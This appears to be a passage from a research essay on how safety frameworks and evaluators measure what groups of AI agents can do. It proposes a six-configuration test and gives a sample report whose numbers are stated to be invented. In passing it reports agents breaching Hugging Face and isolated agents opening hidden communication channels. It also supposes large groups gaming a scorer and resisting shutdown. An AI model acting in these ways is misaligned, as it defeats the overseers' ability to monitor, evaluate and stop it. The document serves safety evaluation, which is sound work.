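However, a developer can't test every configuration, because customers build their own and new ways of coordinating agents can appear months after a model's release. Evaluators therefore have to either test a few configurations or set limits on what the agents achieve, however they achieve it.

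### What the safety frameworks count

Leading developers publish frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The thresholds most closely related to dangerous autonomy mostly concern AI research, and they more often specify what a model achieves than how many copies are used to achieve it.

An early version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a measure close to a task horizon, testing autonomy with "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", according to the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In an October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic methods such as best-of-N, in which a model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best one. Even a single-agent test can therefore understate a model's abilities if it allows too few attempts.

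Anthropic's current policy has two ways to meet its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, describes both from the policy's text. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is AI progress at twice the baseline rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that "progress" means progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity.

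The second test covers every configuration without naming any, because faster progress counts whether it comes from better agents, faster agents or more of them. In November 2026, this led to two different results. Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

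The disadvantage is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, so the policy lets Anthropic act on expectations. But outsiders can't check the forecasts of future models' scores, which are among the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. For AI self-improvement, the Critical level is met by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or an improvement the size of a new model generation in a fifth of the clock time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. The second test measures the speed of the whole company's research, but neither test includes the number of agents.

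OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This wording covers tools but not the number of copies, which left room for a dispute after the attack on Hugging Face. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold works. Another view in the article was that Critical might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. Both arguments leave open whether what hundreds of agents did together counts as a capability of "a model".

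OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. A thousand agents need roughly a thousand times as much monitoring as one.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to counting instances. One of its levels is the ability to fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same total cost as the team. A developer could reach this level with one agent or with hundreds. Another level covers AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

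The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most explicit. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The sources of risk that developers have to consider under the Code include fast operation, running in parallel, access to computing power and other AI systems, and collusion between systems. Evaluators should also adjust the computing power and scaffold in their tests to match what a realistic attacker could do. Developers set their own risk levels, however, so the Code doesn't set a limit on the number of instances.

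| Framework | Instances | Speed | Budget | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only as a replacement for all research staff | Twice the baseline pace of AI progress | Competitive with staff costs | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Not mentioned | A fifth of the clock time per generation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Only as a replacement for a team | Substantially faster AI progress | Comparable to the team's cost | Not mentioned |
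| EU Code | Running in parallel | Fast operation | Computing power | Other AI systems, collusion |

For the three companies, the table covers only the thresholds on AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a separate risk tier for loss of control, one of the four risks that every developer under the EU Code must assess.

Critics say thresholds on research speed are hard to measure. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI has no working definition of a generational improvement or of "several months", and that no outside evaluator checked GPT-5.5 in this category. The post proposes a simpler rule, that companies halt once an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months.

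That rule would be easier to apply, but it covers only a single agent, so it would not have covered a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face. METR called its older measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of work is about 350 hours, more than 20 times as long.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points out a similar gap in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR thinks the report's argument doesn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Many agents could provide that speedup even if each still needed human direction.

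### What evaluators measure in practice

METR acknowledges that its time horizon method doesn't fully specify a budget. It leaves open how many tokens an agent may use, how much computing power it gets for experiments, how much calendar time it has and how often it may query the scoring program. METR considers this unimportant when an agent stops improving at a cost well below that of human labour, but important when the agent is still making progress after spending as much as a person would cost. At $150 an hour, human labour for a 16-hour task costs $2,400. The horizon of an agent that levels off after $50 hardly depends on the budget, but if the agent is still improving at $2,400, its horizon depends on when the evaluator stops it.

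The UK's AI Security Institute has found tasks of the second kind. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), its researchers had models attack a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, or about 14 hours for a human expert. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs more money but no special skill to get this gain. The network had no active defenders, so the gain was measured against a target that doesn't react.

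Scaffolds seem to matter less in METR's tests than many programmers expected. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally criticised METR for not running models in Claude Code or Codex, the products people actually use. The post now carries a correction, because METR had tested both and found no significant difference from its own scaffolds. This surprised one commenter, since results on other tests, including Shen and colleagues', vary widely with the scaffold.

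Noise might hide part of the effect, since METR's intervals are, according to the post, wide enough to conceal real differences. Lawrence Chan of METR replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest. Comparisons between two scaffolds on the same tasks should be more reliable for the same reason. Either way, comparing scaffolds doesn't show what a hundred instances or a hundredfold budget would add.

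Developers also measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic, for example, says Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this figure. The figure measures who does the work, so it would be the same whether one instance or a thousand led each task, and it doesn't show how fast the work goes.

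METR's outside assessment of Anthropic came closer to measuring the result of the whole configuration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises the 11-week investigation. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

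The gap between 12 and 1.9 shows why Anthropic clarified its threshold. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR's reviewers doubted similar surveys. Even if the estimate of 12 were right, progress could rise much less, because research also depends on computing power and on experiments that have to run in sequence. The figures also cover different periods, since today's productivity affects only future models.

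In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of the same report. That estimate has an uncertainty of tens of percent, so the true factor could be above or below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that they hadn't.

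### Experts and hours as two axes

*Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests a measure that suits configurations better. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t. A one-month AGI, for example, beats most experts who have a month. He extends this to (t, n)-AGI, a system that outperforms groups of n experts working together for time t. On this scale, a superintelligence would be roughly a system that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

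The second number matters because tasks with the same total work can be easy or hard to speed up. The table shows how quickly perfectly coordinated groups of experts could finish three tasks that each take one expert 40 hours. The tasks differ only in their critical paths, which are 2, 10 and 36 hours long.

| Experts | Wide task (2-hour path) | Mixed task (10-hour path) | Deep task (36-hour path) |
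|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 4 | 10 hours | 10 hours | 36 hours |
| 20 | 2 hours | 10 hours | 36 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 10 hours | 36 hours |

Suppose one instance works four times as fast as an expert overall, so it finishes each 40-hour task in 10 hours. No number of experts could finish the deep task within 10 hours, but 20 experts would finish the wide task in 2 hours. Reporting only that the agent can do "a 40-hour task" would leave out both facts.

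Because of Brooks's law, a group of 100 experts may do worse in a day than a group of five, so the yardstick works only if groups are allowed to leave members idle. Testing large groups of experts is also extremely expensive. Evaluators could instead time experts on the separate pieces of a task and calculate how fast a group could be.

### A test that varies the configuration

Trammell's proposed experiment, in which growing groups of agents improve NanoGPT, is a good starting point. Trammell warns that it has to separate two possible causes of falling returns. Agents working at the same time may get in each other's way, or the easy improvements may run out as research continues. If a group of 16 made only four times as much progress as one agent, either could be the cause.

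A comparison with one agent over a longer period can separate them. Suppose 16 agents cut the training time by 4% in five days, and one agent needs 30 days to reach the same 4%. Both have had to find improvements worth 4%, so neither had an easier set of ideas. The 16 agents were simply six times faster. In terms of the parallelisation exponent λ,

16^λ = 6, so λ ≈ 0.65

If the group had reached 4% only twice as fast as the single agent, λ would be 0.25. Repeating the comparison with several group sizes would show whether the exponent stays constant or, as Trammell's ceiling implies, drops towards zero.

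If each agent had five days and $10,000, as in METR's NanoGPT runs, testing groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents would cost a total of $850,000. A single agent would need 80 days to spend as much as the group of 16, and 320 days to spend as much as the group of 64. Developers would have replaced the model several times within 320 days, so comparing a group with a single agent on the same budget is practical only up to about 16 agents.

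Evaluators also have to decide whether to give extra agents extra chips. If 16 agents share the 32 chips that METR gave one agent, only four experiments can run at once, because each speedrun experiment needs eight chips. The agents would spend much of their time waiting. This is realistic for a company with a fixed supply of chips, but an attacker with more money can buy more, so evaluators should test both a shared supply and extra chips for the extra agents.

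METR wants a starting program old enough that other agents haven't already made the improvements they can reach, but recent enough that the model hasn't learned later versions in training. Evaluators can't fully meet both conditions with a public contest. A private problem of the same kind would avoid the conflict, but evaluators would have to pay people to establish how hard it is.

The NanoGPT task involves improving one number, so it doesn't test whether a group can finish a long project. Testing that requires tasks with known critical paths, which are easiest to get by building them. Evaluators could plant faults in a large program and have experts time each repair. In a wide version, every fault would have its own failing test, while in a deep version, each repair would reveal the next fault. The agents wouldn't know how the task was built, so they would have to find out whether to divide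 the work.

With a model that has a 16-hour horizon, 40-hour tasks are a good choice. The simple version of METR's curve gives one agent about a 29% chance on them, which leaves room to improve. Evaluators could then run each task in six configurations:

1. One instance with an ordinary budget.
2. One instance with 16 times that budget, starting fresh contexts from its own notes when it needs to.
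3. The same instance with the same larger budget, running four times as fast.
4. Sixteen instances that work separately, after which another instance chooses one result without seeing the score.
5. Sixteen instances that share a message board.
6. Sixteen instances that work under an orchestrator.

Many published comparisons lack configuration 2, which serves as the control. Comparing it with 1 shows the effect of a larger budget, and comparing it with any of the teams shows the effect of dividing that budget among instances. Comparing 4 with 5 shows what communication adds. Configuration 3 shouldn't change the success rate much in an environment that doesn't change on its own, but it would matter if there were a deadline or a defender. Evaluators should record results as they arrive, because one instance with 16 times the budget also takes 16 times as long to spend it.

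### A sample report with invented numbers

The model and all the numbers in this subsection are invented. The test has 20 wide, 20 mixed and 20 deep tasks, each of which would take an expert 40 hours, and each configuration attempts every task three times. An ordinary budget is $50, so the larger budgets are $800, or $20 per hour of expert work. The C compiler cost about the same per human hour. The last three columns show the success rate on each type of task.

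| Configuration | Clock time allowed | Budget | Wide | Mixed | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 10 hours | $50 | 28% | 30% | 28% |
| One instance, larger budget | 160 hours | $800 | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| One instance, larger budget, four times as fast | 40 hours | $800 | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| 16 instances, separate | 10 hours | $800 | 43% | 42% | 38% |
| 16 instances, message board | 10 hours | $800 | 72% | 50% | 38% |
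| 16 instances, orchestrator | 10 hours | $800 | 80% | 55% | 33% |

A success rate p on 40-hour tasks converts into a horizon of

40 × p / (1 − p)

hours on the simple version of METR's curve. This is the horizon that a single agent would need in order to do equally well.

| | Wide | Mixed | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance, $50 | 16 hours | 17 hours | 16 hours |
| One instance, $800 | 43 hours | 40 hours | 33 hours |
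| Best team, $800 | 160 hours | 49 hours | 25 hours |

In this example, an evaluator who tested one instance on an ordinary budget would report a horizon of about 16 hours. On wide work, the model can do as well as an agent with a horizon ten times longer. The larger budget contributes a factor of slightly less than three, and dividing that budget among several agents contributes a factor of almost four. On deep work, the best choice is a single agent with a larger budget, which doubles the horizon.

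The report to a safety team should then state the range of configurations it covers. It might look like this:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, in the developer's own coding scaffold |
| Configurations tested | 1 to 16 instances, normal and fourfold speed, $50 to $800 per task |
| Human help | One instruction at the start |
| Wide work | A working week of it succeeds four times in five, in under 10 hours |
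| Mixed work | A working week of it succeeds about half the time |
| Deep work | A working week of it succeeds slightly less than half the time, and takes one instance up to a week |
| Largest unknowns | More than 16 instances, active defenders, a human planner |
| Trigger for a new test | A tenfold cut in price, a new orchestration method or a better model to act as planner |

The last row covers changes that happen without a new model. If the price per token fell by 90%, an attacker could buy for $800 the work that costs $8,000 today, and the report would no longer describe what an attacker can do with $800.

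The agents' runs would cost $729,000. Having one expert do each of the 60 tasks once, at $150 an hour, would cost another $360,000. A developer could spread the human cost over several models if it kept the tasks out of their training.

### Errors to expect

The success rates would be less certain than they look. With 60 independent attempts, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points. If the three attempts at each task always had the same outcome, the 60 would be equivalent to only 20 independent attempts, and the margin would be about 22 points. The orchestrator's lead over the single agent on mixed work, 55% against 50%, could easily be luck. Detecting a true difference of five points would take about 1,570 independent attempts per configuration. A score of 55% with a margin of 13 points corresponds to a horizon of about 29 to 84 hours.

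Picking the configuration with the highest score also tends to overstate its success rate. If all five of the $800 configurations had a true success rate of 50%, the highest of the five scores would still be about 57% on average. Evaluators can correct this by retesting the chosen configuration on new tasks.

Separate instances may find ways to communicate, as OpenAI's July agents did. If the supposedly isolated agents in the fourth configuration did so, communication would appear to add nothing, because they would already have it. Evaluators would need to check the agents' records for hidden channels and keep the whole test off the internet.

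The tests could also understate what a group of agents can do. An evaluator might spend months adjusting the scaffold for one agent but only an afternoon on the orchestrator's instructions. Cursor's engineers went through several failed designs before finding one that kept a week-long project moving. Developers that train their models to work in teams would get more from them than an outside evaluator using a general-purpose scaffold. Evaluators should report how much effort went into each configuration and let the developer submit its own best design.

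A task's known critical path comes from the solution its designers had in mind. Agents might find a shorter one, for instance by guessing several hidden faults at once, and a deep task would then turn out to be wide. Existing long tasks can also be less deep than they seem. A commenter on the scaffold discussion complained that a supposed 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks stapled together. If an orchestrator does far better than a task's critical path should allow, evaluators should look for a shortcut before they credit the team.

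Results from 16 agents may also not carry over to 1,200. A larger group can reach a performance limit that a small one never does, but it can also use strategies that are impractical for a small one, such as sacrificing members to learn how a scorer works. A few runs with several hundred agents, even without a matching single-agent control, would show whether the trend from the smaller groups continues. Evaluators could have people try to shut the agents down in some of those runs, since the effect of resistance on a group is hardest to estimate from tests in which nobody resists.
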